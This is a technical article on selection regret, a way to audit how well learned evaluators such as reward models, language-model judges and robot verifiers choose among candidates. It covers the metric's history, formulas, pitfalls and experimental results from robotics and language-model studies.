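# Regret against the best available candidate as a test of selection by a learned evaluator

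## How a learned evaluator chooses among candidates

Selection regret measures how much worse a trained scorer's choice is than the best option in the same set. Such choices are common in current AI. For example, a language model may write sixteen answers to a question, or a robot's planner may work out twenty ways to grasp a bottle. The scorer gives each option a number, and the system uses only the highest-scoring one, showing that answer to the user or carrying out that grasp. Regret is calculated afterwards, with better information about how good each option was, and is zero if the scorer chose the best one.

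A generator proposes the options for a decision, which form the candidate pool. A trained model, the learned evaluator, scores them, and the system acts on the candidate with the highest score. *FlashEvaluator* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the generator–evaluator framework and traces its use in language processing to the "N-best reranking" of the early 2000s, when a translation or speech-recognition system produced a list of likely sentences and a second model reordered it. The paper applies the framework to the recommender system of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. There, a first stage cuts millions of items down to a few hundred, a generator arranges these into several candidate lists, and an evaluator picks the list that the user sees. The result can be no better than the best list the generator proposed. Most evaluators score each candidate separately, while the one at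 Kuaishou processes all the lists together and can compare them, but in both cases the system selects the candidate with the highest score.

The plainest version is best-of-N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write it out as an algorithm with three steps:

1. Draw N responses to the same prompt, independently, from the same model.
2. Ask the evaluator for a score for each response.
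3. Return the response with the highest score.

The generator does not change, so any improvement over a single draw comes from the evaluator's choice. Choosing among N candidates takes N generations and N scorings instead of one generation.

### Four kinds of evaluator

A reward model is a network that developers typically fit to people's preferences between answers, so that it gives a higher score to the answer people would probably prefer. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, a language model writes many solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and a reward model picks one. The reward model's score estimates how good a solution is, and the experimenters can separately look up whether the final answer is correct.

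A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers, used in place of a purpose-built scorer. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) groups such judges with simulators and translation metrics as substitutes for real outcomes that are expensive to collect. For a judge, those outcomes are the preferences of human readers. The candidates can also be whole models, as when a developer has a judge grade the output of ten chat models and deploys the one with the best average grade.

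In *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a robot uses a learned verifier to choose its movements. The generator is a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision step it samples N short sequences of movements, a small verifier scores them, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. To train the verifier, the researchers run the policy many times, label every step of a successful run as good and every step of a failed run as bad, and fit a classifier to tell the two apart. A high score therefore means that a movement resembles those in successful runs, which is useful evidence that it will work but does not guarantee it. The choice matters little while the arm moves through empty space, because the sampled movements are nearly alike, but just before a grasp they diverge and a wrong pick can ruin the attempt.

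The last kind of evaluator uses a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, often as video. A planner can then score each action by its predicted future. Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026), in *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, tested this on 48 scenes in which a robot could choose among four pushes. Their scorer identified the best push in all 48 scenes when it saw futures rendered by the simulator. When the same scorer saw futures generated by DreamDojo, a learned world model, it found the best push 27.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The weakness was in the generated video, but the planner's scores alone would not have revealed it, because they still ranked one push above the others.

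### Why an audit needs a second measure

An evaluator's scores alone cannot show a developer how often it picks the wrong candidate. The system chooses the candidate with the highest score in its pool, so the shortfall against the best candidate, measured by those same scores, is zero at every decision, whether the evaluator is excellent or assigns scores at random.

Watching the scores over time does not help much. Adding candidates to a pool can only raise the top score or leave it where it was, so a larger N looks like progress whatever happens to the answers. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N at first improved on the base model's accuracy and then lost ground as N grew, while the reward model's score for the winning answers stayed high. They put this down to errors at the far end of the distribution: a reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still overrate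 a few strange ones, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one of those. (Even an evaluator with no bias tends to overrate its winners, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.)

The scores can also rank the candidates badly wrong. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 control policies for each of several simulated tasks, using only logged data, and found that nearly every policy's own network overestimated its value. In the tasks with a humanoid body, these estimates made one algorithm, D4PG, appear to produce the best policy when it had produced the worst. Fitting a new value network to each finished policy, from the same data, removed much of the overestimation.

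A second learned estimate can serve as an outside check and expose errors in the first, but it is probably a weak check, since two networks that learn from the same logs may well share the same gaps. An audit works better with a measure that people have independent reason to trust, called the reference evaluator. Depending on the task, this might be a human label, a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a stronger model or the result of carrying the action out. The best available candidate is the one in the pool that the reference evaluator scores highest. Selection regret is that candidate's reference score minus the reference score of the candidate the system chose.

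The grasping experiment of Hong and colleagues shows what the second measure adds. A planner proposes grasps for a bottle moving across the scene, and the researchers score each grasp using three recorded executions. On 195 scenes with at least sixteen workable grasps, a randomly chosen grasp succeeded 47.5% of the time. Their verifier, choosing among sixteen, reached 68.8%, a gain of 21 points. When the researchers instead picked the grasp that did best on two of its executions and scored it on the third, the success rate was 85.4%. More than half of the verifier's failures could therefore have been avoided by choosing better from the same grasps, without improving the planner. A developer with only the first two figures might reasonably have attributed those failures to hard scenes.

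The reference evaluator usually can't be used to choose among candidates because its result comes too late or takes too many resources to obtain. A robot grasping a moving bottle, for example, can't test a grasp before deciding whether to use it. Paine and colleagues ran every policy for 100 episodes to learn its actual value, which is easy in a simulator but much harder in a hospital. The learned evaluator uses what is available at the time of the decision, and the reference evaluator is applied afterwards, often to a sample of decisions. The reference evaluator is the more trusted of the two, but it can still be wrong.

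### Where the idea of regret comes from

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a rule for deciding when one cannot attach probabilities to the possible states of the world. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) defines the loss of an act in a given state as the income the person could have had by acting in full knowledge of that state, minus the income the act yields. The rule is to choose the act whose largest possible loss is smallest.

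One of his examples shows that the loss leaves out anything the choice cannot affect, a property that matters for audits. A person must guess whether the odd coin among three is a penny or a dime. The person pays a tax of 10 if it is a penny, receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime, and pays a penalty of 8 for a wrong guess. The loss excludes the tax and the bonus because no guess can change them. It includes only the penalty, plus a small fee if the person pays to inspect a coin first. Selection regret has the same property, and a question so hard that every candidate answer is equally wrong adds nothing to it, however poor the result for the user.

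An audit uses Savage's subtraction but little else from his method. The state of the world becomes one prompt or scene, the acts become the candidates, and the reference score replaces income. Since the reference scores are already known, the auditor is no longer guarding against the worst state and will more often average the losses over many decisions.

Savage preferred the word "loss" because he thought "regret" was "charged with emotion" and might suggest that the person always finds out about the loss. Selection regret is a difference between two scores, not a feeling, and it exists whether or not anyone discovers it. In deployment, usually nobody discovers it, because the robot executes one grasp and the other fifteen are never tried.

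Statisticians who work on ranking and selection arrived at the same quantity through a practical problem, finding the best of a finite set of simulated designs, such as factory layouts, from noisy runs. For a long time they mostly judged a procedure by its probability of picking the best design, which treats all errors alike. A procedure that errs half the time and loses $2 per error loses $1 per use on average. One that errs once in fifty uses and loses $500 per error loses $10 per use, although it is right far more often. Expected opportunity cost, the average value lost by not choosing the best design, correctly ranks the first procedure above the second. The older criterion persists in machine learning, where Feng and colleagues' formal goal for their evaluator is a low probability of missing the best list, regardless of how much worse the chosen list is.

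In computer science the comparison grew out of algorithm selection, a problem that dates to a 1976 paper by John Rice. Different programs are fastest on different instances of a problem, so choosing a program for each instance can save time. Researchers compare a selector with two baselines. The "virtual best solver" always uses the best program for the instance at hand, and the "single best solver" always uses the program that is best on average across all instances. A selector's score is the share of the gap between them that it closes. Viola applies this set-up to learned evaluators, with robot policies or language models in place of programs, and defines regret as the real success rate lost, averaged over tasks, when the evaluator picks a policy for each task.

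The test derives most directly from offline policy evaluation, which tries to estimate how well a control policy would perform from records of another policy's behaviour, without running it. Paine and colleagues defined regret@k in 2020, and Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, included it in a public benchmark with 10 to 96 policies per task. Regret@k is the actual value of the best policy in the whole set minus the actual value of the best policy among the k with the highest estimates. A larger k suits a team that can try a short list for real before committing. When k is 1, there is no trial, and the result is selection regret. Establishing the actual values takes many runs, and Fu and colleagues ran each policy for at least a thousand episodes.

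*JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark for debt-collection policies, reports the regret of policy selection in dollars per decision. These figures need some care to interpret, because one candidate, labelled SMS, was the best by the reference in all 190 runs. A rule that always chose SMS would have had no regret, and every error in the benchmark came from a noisy estimate ranking another candidate above SMS.

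Regret has two other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. In online learning, cumulative regret adds up the shortfall from every round while an algorithm is still learning which option is best. Selection regret concerns a single choice from a fixed pool, and *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard term for this one-shot kind, "simple regret". In the theory of Huang and colleagues, regret is the distance to a comparator with high true reward, which need not be among the N responses drawn. Regret in that sense can be large because the model never wrote a good answer, even if the evaluator picked the best one available.

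## What regret measures, and what it leaves out

Let r(c) stand for the reference evaluator's score for candidate c. As a formula, the regret of one decision is

regret = r(best available candidate) − r(chosen candidate).

Regret is the reference score of the best candidate in the pool minus the score of the candidate the system chose. It is never negative, because the chosen candidate is also in the pool, and it is zero when the system chose the best candidate or one that ties with it. An auditor averages regret over a sample of decisions. Mean regret keeps the units of the reference score, such as dollars or points of accuracy. If the reference score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, mean regret is the share of decisions where the system chose a failing candidate when another in the pool would have succeeded.

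Regret depends on the learned evaluator's scores only through the candidate they select, so an auditor can compare a judge that marks out of 100 with a reward model with unbounded scores. If the reference evaluator adds the same amount to every candidate's score in a pool, that amount also cancels out, like the tax and the bonus in Savage's coin example.

*Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity to compare methods for choosing among 43 vision-language models. Each method picks a model for a new image-recognition task from a text description alone, and its regret is the accuracy of the best model on that task minus the accuracy of the one it picked. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses "selection regret" differently, to mean the hit rate of one model that picks favourites minus the hit rate of another. That difference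 can be negative because the comparison is with a second fallible selector rather than the best item in the pool.

### Both scores from one reference

Both scores in the subtraction must come from the same reference evaluator. Suppose the reference evaluator gives the best candidate 0.90 and the chosen one 0.60, so regret is 0.30. If the learned evaluator gave the chosen candidate 0.95, subtracting that score from 0.90 yields −0.05, as if the system had chosen something better than the best candidate. If the learned evaluator marks out of 100, the result is about −94, which is meaningless. Taking both scores from the learned evaluator always gives zero, because the chosen candidate is the one it scored highest. Mixing the two evaluators is an easy mistake because the log already contains the chosen candidate's learned score, while its reference score takes work to obtain.

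The scores being compared must also be measured under the same conditions. Wu (2026), in *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions*, audited a self-driving planner that chooses among 32 proposed trajectories and found that changing how the software batched its scoring shifted the reference scores slightly. The differences between good trajectories were also small, so Wu recomputed the scores in identical batches.

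In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot model that generates actions together with an image of the expected result. To measure how one choice of action affected the whole task, they returned the simulator to the same state for each candidate and executed the candidate's first 16 actions. The same policy then took over, with the same schedule of random seeds, until the robot succeeded or ran out of time. Without a common continuation, one candidate might look better only because the robot chose better actions afterwards.

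The chosen candidate must also come from the pool, but a language model used as the evaluator may return an answer that doesn't. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a model answers a multiple-choice question about a long video eight times, and a second model watches the video again to pick one of the answers. The second model sometimes returned an option that none of the eight samples had given, in under 1% of cases for some pairings of model and benchmark and in about 13% for the worst. If all eight samples are wrong and the outside answer is right, regret is 0 − 1 = −1, which cancels an error elsewhere in the average. The paper's strict scoring rule counts answers from outside the pool as wrong. On the TempCompass benchmark, this rule lowered the measured accuracy of the verifier Muse Spark 1.1 from 87.2% to 83.3%.

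### A worked example

An example pool has four answers, A to D, with reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20. A random choice would score 0.60 on average. The table shows what each choice would give.

| Chosen answer | Reference score | Regret | Regret ÷ range | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 33% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0% |
| D | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 | −133% |

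An evaluator that picks C has a regret of 0.30 but does no better than random choice, which scores 0.60 on average. Picking D gives a regret of 0.70, the largest possible in this pool.

The last two columns put regret on a scale. Normalised regret divides it by the pool's range, the best reference score minus the worst, so that 0 is the best possible choice and 1 the worst:

normalised regret = regret ÷ (best score − worst score).

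Recovery compares the evaluator's gain over random choice with the largest gain that any choice could have made:

recovery = (chosen score − average score) ÷ (best score − average score).

The top of that fraction equals (best score − average score) minus the regret, so the formula can also be written as

recovery = 1 − regret ÷ (best score − average score).

The quantity in brackets is the expected regret of a random choice. Recovery is therefore 100% when regret is zero, 0% when regret equals that amount, and negative when regret exceeds it. The success rates in the grasping experiment by Hong and colleagues give a mean regret of 16.6 points and a recovery of 56%.

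### Where the scaled versions mislead

Developers scale regret because a loss of two points can mean different things on different tasks. A method that loses two points has chosen well if the candidate models range from 50% to 90% accuracy, but has chosen the worst one if they range from 88% to 90%. Normalised regret separates these cases, but it discards the size of the loss. When four answers score between 0.500 and 0.501, picking the worst gives a normalised regret of 1, the same as picking the worst from a pool that ranges from terrible to excellent.

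Another weakness, which Kwon and colleagues point out, is that one very poor candidate inflates the range and makes every other choice look better. In the worked example, D is such a candidate. Without D, picking C still gives a regret of 0.30, but the range shrinks from 0.70 to 0.30, so normalised regret rises from 0.43 to 1.00. Recovery is just as sensitive, because D lowers the average for a random choice. Removing D takes the recovery for C from 0% to −80%. A team could improve both figures by adding very poor candidates to its pools, without changing the answers users get.

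Kwon and colleagues' remedy uses the outlier rule from box plots. They set a floor at the lower quartile of the candidates' scores minus one and a half times the distance between the quartiles, and measure the range from the best score down to the lowest one above the floor. A candidate below the floor can still be selected, and choosing it can give a value greater than 1. The method suits a pool of 43 models better than a pool of four, where the quartiles depend on very few numbers; in the worked example, the rule would leave D in the range. Even with large pools, the result depends on which candidates are in the pool, so they also report plain regret.

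If every candidate has the same reference score, both scaled measures become zero divided by zero. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by putting a small constant in the denominator. Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, assign zero instead. They compare the 30 action sequences that a planner rates best with the 30 that actually end nearest the goal, and divide the gap by the range over all 300 sequences. Their convention is reasonable, but it makes the average count these cases as perfect selection, even though any choice would have scored the same.

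Recovery avoids most of these zeros if the auditor averages before dividing. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) defines recovery as a ratio of averages over all prompts, not an average of per-prompt ratios. Pools with almost no spread then add almost nothing to the numerator or the denominator. If recovery were calculated separately for each prompt, a pool in which random choice loses only 0.001 could give a recovery of −300% over a difference no user would notice.

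Ties in the learned scores cause a different problem, because the outcome then depends on how the software breaks them. Landesberg gives the example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 that a judge scores equally. A random pick among them is worth about 0.74 on average, so the expected regret is 0.16 and recovery is zero. Such ties are common with language-model judges. Landesberg's judge could give scores from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and in 99% of pools at least two answers tied for the top score.

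Many programs break ties by taking the first candidate on the list, which can make an evaluator look slightly better or worse than it is. In one experiment by Yuan and colleagues, choosing at random succeeded 50.2% of the time, and choosing by the robot model's own value estimate succeeded 51.6% of the time. When they broke ties at random, the second rate fell to 50.3%, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from the order of the list. Averaging the reference scores of the tied candidates removes this effect.

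Ties in the reference scores do not distort plain regret. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) tests methods that choose which of several models should predict whether a student will drop out of an online course. At least two models were right for 78% of the students, so the "correct" choice was often an arbitrary pick among tied models. Three learned selectors differed widely in how often they agreed with that choice (36% to 52%) but little in mean regret (0.089 to 0.101). Always using the best single model gave a lower mean regret of 0.059.

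### Losses that better scoring cannot recover

Regret compares the choice with the rest of the pool, and a better option may exist that the generator never proposed. Wu splits the total loss accordingly. Let u\* be the best reference score in some larger set of options, u(pool) the best score in the pool, and u(chosen) the score of the chosen candidate. Adding and subtracting u(pool) gives

u\* − u(chosen) = [u\* − u(pool)] + [u(pool) − u(chosen)].

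The first bracket is support regret, the loss due to the pool lacking a better option, and the second is selection regret. The identity holds for each decision and for averages. In the worked example, suppose a human expert could have written an answer worth 0.97. Picking C then loses 0.37, of which 0.07 is support regret and 0.30 is selection regret.

If a developer changes only the scores, the average result cannot exceed the average for the best candidate in each pool. Selection regret is therefore the largest improvement that any new evaluator, recalibration or reranker could bring. Reducing support regret requires changing the generator.

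That limit can be small. In tests of Wu's own planner on logged driving scenes, selection regret was 0.0125 on a score that combines safety, progress and comfort. Wu then trained 216 variants of a recalibrated scorer, and none of the configurations improved both halves of the validation scenes under two random seeds. One of the more repeatable ones reduced regret by about 0.0001, less than 1% of the possible reduction. It changed the chosen trajectory in four of 64 scenes, and in three of those the new trajectory had the same score as the old one.

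Wu lists support regret as "indeterminate" because the experiment recorded no trajectories outside the 32 candidates, so it cannot show whether the planner needed better proposals. The failed recalibrations are consistent with a poor pool, but selection regret was 0.0125, so the pool did contain better choices than those the planner made. Measuring support regret requires a set of options from outside the pool, and a more generous set makes the figure larger. Selection regret needs no such set, which is much of its practical appeal.

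The same split appears in work on language models. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization*, call the two parts the generation gap and the selection gap. They study an assistant that samples several answers from a model it cannot retrain and learns from a user's feedback which one to show, so it controls only the selection gap. In their analysis, a larger pool shrinks the generation gap but makes selection harder, because more candidates are nearly as good as the best one. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, describe a similar trade-off for an office assistant that makes extra attempts at a finished task and grades them itself. The extra attempts include better ones, but errors in the self-grading reduce the benefit.

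Support regret is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because one of the listed options is correct, so the best possible accuracy is 100%. The video experiments in *Selecting or Solving?* include 1,837 questions from the Video-Holmes benchmark. At least one of eight sampled answers was correct for 78.8% of these questions. The best verifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 62.0% accuracy, and a randomly chosen sample would have reached 55.6%. The total loss of 38.0 points consists of 21.2 points of support regret, which even a perfect verifier could not remove, and 16.8 points of selection regret. Recovery was 28%. Strict scoring, which rejects answers from outside the pool, would add a little over one point to selection regret.

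To help the generator see more of the video, the researchers gave it tools to zoom, crop, fetch extra frames and locate objects. They tested this on 500 questions from EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos. The ceiling did not rise, as the share of questions with a correct answer in the pool stayed the same to three decimal places. The researchers' explanation is that the tools produced no new correct answers. The share would also have stayed the same if the tools had gained some questions and lost as many others. In either case, support regret did not fall, and a perfect verifier would have gained nothing overall. Giving the same tools to a stronger model lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points, which is within the noise.

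This result comes from one benchmark, and the ceiling may be a coarse measure there. EgoSchema questions have five options, so eight attempts can include the right letter by luck. If better evidence turned a lucky guess into a well-founded answer, the ceiling would not change, although the answer might be easier for a verifier to identify as correct.

### A pool in which everything is harmful

An evaluator can have zero regret and still select an unsafe output. Suppose a medical chatbot drafts four replies to a parent's question about fever medicine, and each recommends an overdose. If a physician scores all four at −1, the evaluator's regret is zero whichever reply it selects. If the physician instead grades them by severity, at −1, −2, −4 and −8, an evaluator that selects the least dangerous reply has zero regret and 100% recovery, because the pool contained nothing better, even though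 the child would still get an overdose.

Support regret reveals the problem if the outside set contains a safe reply. Ordinary regret also reveals it if the auditor counts "decline to answer" as a candidate. If declining scores 0, it becomes the best available candidate, and sending the −1 reply gives a regret of 1. Whether the audit detects a problem can therefore depend on what the auditor includes in the pool. Comparing the selected reply with a baseline chosen without the evaluator can also expose the harm, provided the baseline comes from outside the pool, since a random pick from four overdoses is still an overdose.

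Pools with no good candidates also lower mean regret. If a developer replaced the generator with a worse one, so that half the pools held only equally bad candidates, those pools would each contribute zero and the mean could fall by half. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests methods that pick three of 16 proposed changes to an AI experiment before anyone sees the results. In some pools, no change brings an improvement. The paper excludes those pools from a ranking measure that rewards only positive gains but includes them in mean regret, where picking the least damaging change counts as a perfect decision.

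Yuan and colleagues examined 48 robot decisions in simulated kitchen tasks and executed all 16 candidates for each. At 42 of the decisions, the candidates either all succeeded or all failed, so ranking them could not have changed the outcome. A perfect chooser would have succeeded at 38 decisions (79.2%). At the other ten, every candidate failed, yet those decisions contribute zero regret to the audit.

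Only six of the 48 decisions had mixed outcomes, and at all six the robot model's own value estimate picked a failing candidate. Its regret averages 12.5 points over all 48 decisions and 100 points over those six. The smaller figure measures how much better selection could have improved the robot's overall success, and the larger one measures how the evaluator did when its choice could change the outcome. An audit should probably report both, along with the number of pools that had no good option. Six decisions are too few to show that the value estimate selects badly, especially since successes were rare in those pools and a random choice would have found only about one.

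### Search failures and scoring failures in robot planning

Selection regret covers only the candidates in the pool, so when none of them succeeds, it can't show whether the evaluator would have recognised a success. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in planners that use world models.

The planners receive a goal image and score each sequence of actions by the distance between the world model's predicted outcome and that goal. A search procedure called the cross-entropy method looks for the sequence with the lowest score. It draws 300 sequences at random, keeps the ten with the lowest scores, draws new ones around those, and repeats this up to 30 times. A failure can have two causes. In a search failure, the procedure never tried a good sequence that would have scored better than the one it chose. In a scoring failure, a bad sequence scores at least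 as well as a good one.

The first environment was PushT, in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Jia and colleagues built 64 development tasks from recorded demonstrations. Each task starts at the beginning of a 30-step stretch of a demonstration, and its goal is where that stretch ends, so the demonstrated actions are a known solution. For every task, they saved 900 of the 9,000 sequences the search had considered and executed all 900 in the simulator.

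The lowest-cost saved sequence succeeded on 44 of the 64 tasks, and at least one of the 900 saved sequences would have succeeded on 47. In the terms of Wu's identity, three of the 20 failures were selection regret, which a perfect chooser would have avoided, and 17 were support regret, where no saved sequence would have succeeded. The researchers trained 20 rerankers on the executed results, and none chose better than the original cost.

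They then calculated the planner's own cost for the known solution. In 17 of the 20 failures, it was lower than the cost of every saved sequence, so the planner would have picked the solution if the search had found it. In one task, the solution's cost was 0.091, against 0.33 for the best of the 900. These were the same 17 tasks in which no saved sequence worked.

Support regret cannot show whether adding a good option to the pool helps the system. The addition always reduces support regret, but the system benefits only if the evaluator chooses that option. Otherwise the loss moves into selection regret. On PushT, the evaluator could be trusted to choose, and adding 100 stretches of similar demonstrations to the final pool raised successes on 96 official test episodes from 62 to 78 with one world model and from 68 to 82 with another. All 30 episodes that changed from failure to success had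 been search failures, and none of the ten scoring failures in that set improved.

The result was the opposite on Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The planner failed 67 of 112 tasks with the first world model and 85 with the second, and the known solution never scored better than everything the search had tried. Adding demonstrations to the pool made almost no difference, because the planner picked a demonstration in only one task with the first model and in none with the second.

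To find out why, the researchers calculated the cost from the real final image of each executed plan as well as from the predicted image. They used AUROC to measure how well each version separated successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would give 0.5. The cost reached 0.94 on real images and 0.54 on predicted ones. The rule for judging a final scene was therefore sound, and the fault lay in the predictions, much as in the robot-pushing test by Hong and colleagues.

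The model's errors also made the planner's preferred plans look better than the known solution. On average, the model predicted a cost of 0.32 for the preferred plans and 0.58 for the known solution, whose real cost is zero. Whenever the plan with the lowest predicted cost failed, its real cost was higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. In those cases, an auditor who subtracted the solution's real cost from the chosen plan's predicted cost, instead of its real cost, would typically have understated the loss by more than half.

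A further test measured selection regret on fixed pools. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, the researchers retrieved 30 stretches of demonstration and executed them all. At least one worked in 95% of tasks. The first world model's choice succeeded in 50% and a random choice in 45%, so regret was 45 points and recovery was about 10%. The same cost function picked a success in 80% of tasks when applied to real outcomes instead of predicted ones, so about 30 of the 45 points came from faulty predictions and 15 from the cost function itself. On the 900 saved PushT sequences, the corresponding regret was four points.

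Jia and colleagues link these results with a bound on selection regret. Write the predicted cost of a plan as its real cost plus an error. If the errors average zero, are independent of the real costs and have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with spread σ, the expected regret from choosing the cheapest of N fixed candidates is at most

2σ√(2 ln N).

Errors shared by all candidates cancel, so σ measures only the error that differs between them. When σ is small, the chosen plan is close to the best in the pool, and a failure usually means that the pool contained nothing better. When σ is large, the top-ranked plan is often just the one that the model overrates most. The bound assumes a pool fixed in advance, but the search keeps drawing new candidates near those currently ranked best, so the authors use the bound to make predictions and not as a guarantee.

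The authors predicted that a larger search would help only where errors were small. With four times as many candidates, successes on PushT rose from 62 to 70 for the first world model and from 68 to 70 for the second. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks for the first model, yet successes fell from 45 to 43. The second model's successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, more than the authors had expected, though a change of that size could be chance.

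Where the world model's choice was unreliable, skipping it gave better results. Executing the plain average of the 30 retrieved demonstrations solved 127 of the 168 new Metaworld tasks, while letting the model choose among the same 30 solved at most 87. The average also brought the object itself to its goal more often than the model's choices did. However, the retrieval step had been given the goal position of the robot's hand, and without that information the average solved only 13 tasks.

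The cause of failure can change even when the task stays the same. The researchers kept the PushT tasks and the search unchanged but stored the world model's predictor at lower numerical precision. With the first model, scoring failures rose from 22% of all failures at full precision to 80% at six bits. The second model showed no similar shift until four bits. Compressing a model to make it run faster could therefore mean that generating more candidates no longer helps a planner that would have benefited from them before.

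All the experiments took place in simulation, and the evidence for search failures comes from PushT and one other simple two-dimensional environment. The method needs a known solution for every failure it diagnoses, which developers will often lack outside a benchmark. On the development tasks, it compared that solution with only a tenth of the sequences the search had tried, so an unsaved sequence might have scored better than the solution. Simply comparing the planner's success rate with that of the averaged demonstrations would have led to the same remedy as the method in every setting tested.

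## When selection does worse than no selection

Positive regret shows that the evaluator missed a better candidate, but it does not show harmful selection, where the result is worse than it would have been without the evaluator. Showing harm requires a comparison with a baseline, which is whatever the system would have chosen without the evaluator. In the worked example, an evaluator that picks B has a regret of 0.20 but still does 0.10 better than random choice on average, while one that picks D does 0.40 worse.

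### How much regret an evaluator can afford

Hong and colleagues connect the two claims with a short identity. The evaluator's gain over a random candidate is the chosen score minus the pool's average score. Adding and subtracting the best score in the pool gives

chosen − average = (best − average) − (best − chosen).

The same holds for averages over many decisions, where it reads

gain over random choice = candidate opportunity − selection loss.

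Selection loss is the same as mean selection regret. Candidate opportunity, the denominator of recovery, is the gain of a perfect chooser over random choice. Selection therefore does worse than random choice on average exactly when mean regret exceeds the opportunity. In the worked example the opportunity is 0.30, so B does better than random choice with a regret of 0.20, and D does worse with a regret of 0.70.

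If an evaluator's scores are unrelated to quality, selection neither helps nor hurts on average. The evaluator's pick is as good as a random one, so its regret equals the opportunity. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows this on GSM8K maths problems, using a language model of about a billion parameters that wrote 32 answers to each problem. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and a perfect checker choosing among the 32 reached 77.2%. When the experimenters flipped a tenth of the checker's verdicts at random, accuracy fell to 53.1%. It fell to 28.7% with three tenths flipped and to 21.1% with half flipped, which is statistically the same as not selecting. A checker that judged only the answer's format reached 21.3%.

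Noise in the scores can thus use up the whole benefit of selection without pushing the result below random choice. To do harm over many decisions, an evaluator must tend to give its highest score to candidates that are worse than the pool's average. (In a small sample of decisions, that can also happen by chance.)

### A grasp verifier that fell below random choice

In the moving-bottle experiment of Hong and colleagues, one verifier made selection worse than random choice, though others improved on it. Random choice succeeded 47.5% of the time and the held-out reference 85.4%, so selection could raise success by about 38 percentage points. The possible gain may be somewhat larger, because the reference choice was based on only two executions of each grasp and could miss the best one.

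The researchers first trained verifiers directly on success labels from 16 scenes, about 280 executed grasps. A verifier takes the initial scene and the planned movement as input and predicts whether the grasp will hold. The neural network verifier did best when choosing between two candidates and got worse with larger pools, ending at 43.7%, below random choice. A second verifier, built from decision trees and trained on the same labels, reached 59.6%. The labels therefore contained useful information, and the harm came from what the network learned from them.

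Predicting whether a grasp will succeed is much harder than recognising afterwards whether it did. A simple classifier trained on 16 labelled scenes separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.85 when given a 1.2-second clip of the gripper closing. A verifier given only the plan reached 0.70, even with all 158 labelled scenes. Hong and colleagues use this difference in their Read-to-Verify method. The clip classifier scores many unlabelled recordings, and the verifier learns to predict those scores from the scene and the plan, so it needs no recording when the robot has to choose.

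The table compares the verifiers on the same pools. The selection losses are approximate because the reference chose among sixteen grasps and some pools held more.

| How the grasp was chosen | Success | Gain over random | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural verifier, direct training | 43.7% | −3.8 | 41.7 |
| Tree verifier, direct training | 59.6% | +12.1 | 25.8 |
| Neural verifier, Read-to-Verify | 60.9% | +13.4 | 24.5 |
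| Tree verifier, Read-to-Verify | 69.0% | +21.5 | 16.4 |

The opportunity is the same in every row, so the differences in success come entirely from differences in selection loss. Better training turned the neural verifier from harmful to helpful without any change to the planner.

The gain from Read-to-Verify seems to come from the extra recordings. On the full evaluation set of 512 scenes, the method raised the neural verifier's success from 59.2% to 69.4%, while a control that used the same additional grasps without their recordings reached 57.1%. With 16 labelled scenes and 1,080 unlabelled recordings, the method did about as well as direct training on 128 labelled scenes (68.2% against 68.4%). All of these results are from simulation.

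### The Cosmos Policy audit

In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a smaller harm with a different cause. They audited the value selector of Cosmos Policy, the robot model that Yuan and colleagues studied. This selector executes whichever sampled movement has the highest value estimate from the model.

The audit covered 263 decision points, or states, from four simulated kitchen tasks. At each state the researchers sampled eight candidate movements and tested them much as Yuan and colleagues had, restoring the state for each one and letting the base policy finish the task. They tested each candidate twice, then used the same table of outcomes to score every way of choosing among the candidates.

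The value selector's success rate was 1.66 points lower than that of random choice. The 95% interval excluded zero whether the researchers resampled states (−2.97 to −0.31) or whole episodes (−2.49 to −0.71).

In 215 of the 263 states (82%), all eight candidates had the same outcome in both runs, so the choice between them made no difference. The whole deficit therefore comes from the other 48 states, where it averages about nine points per state. Most of it arose in one task, turning on a stove, where the value selector did 3.87 points worse than random, compared with 0.77 points worse across the other three tasks. But the stove task also supplied 33 of the 48 states in which the choice mattered. Per such state, the selector lost about nine points on the stove task and ten on the others, so its larger deficit on the stove task probably came from having more of these states, not from choosing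 worse.

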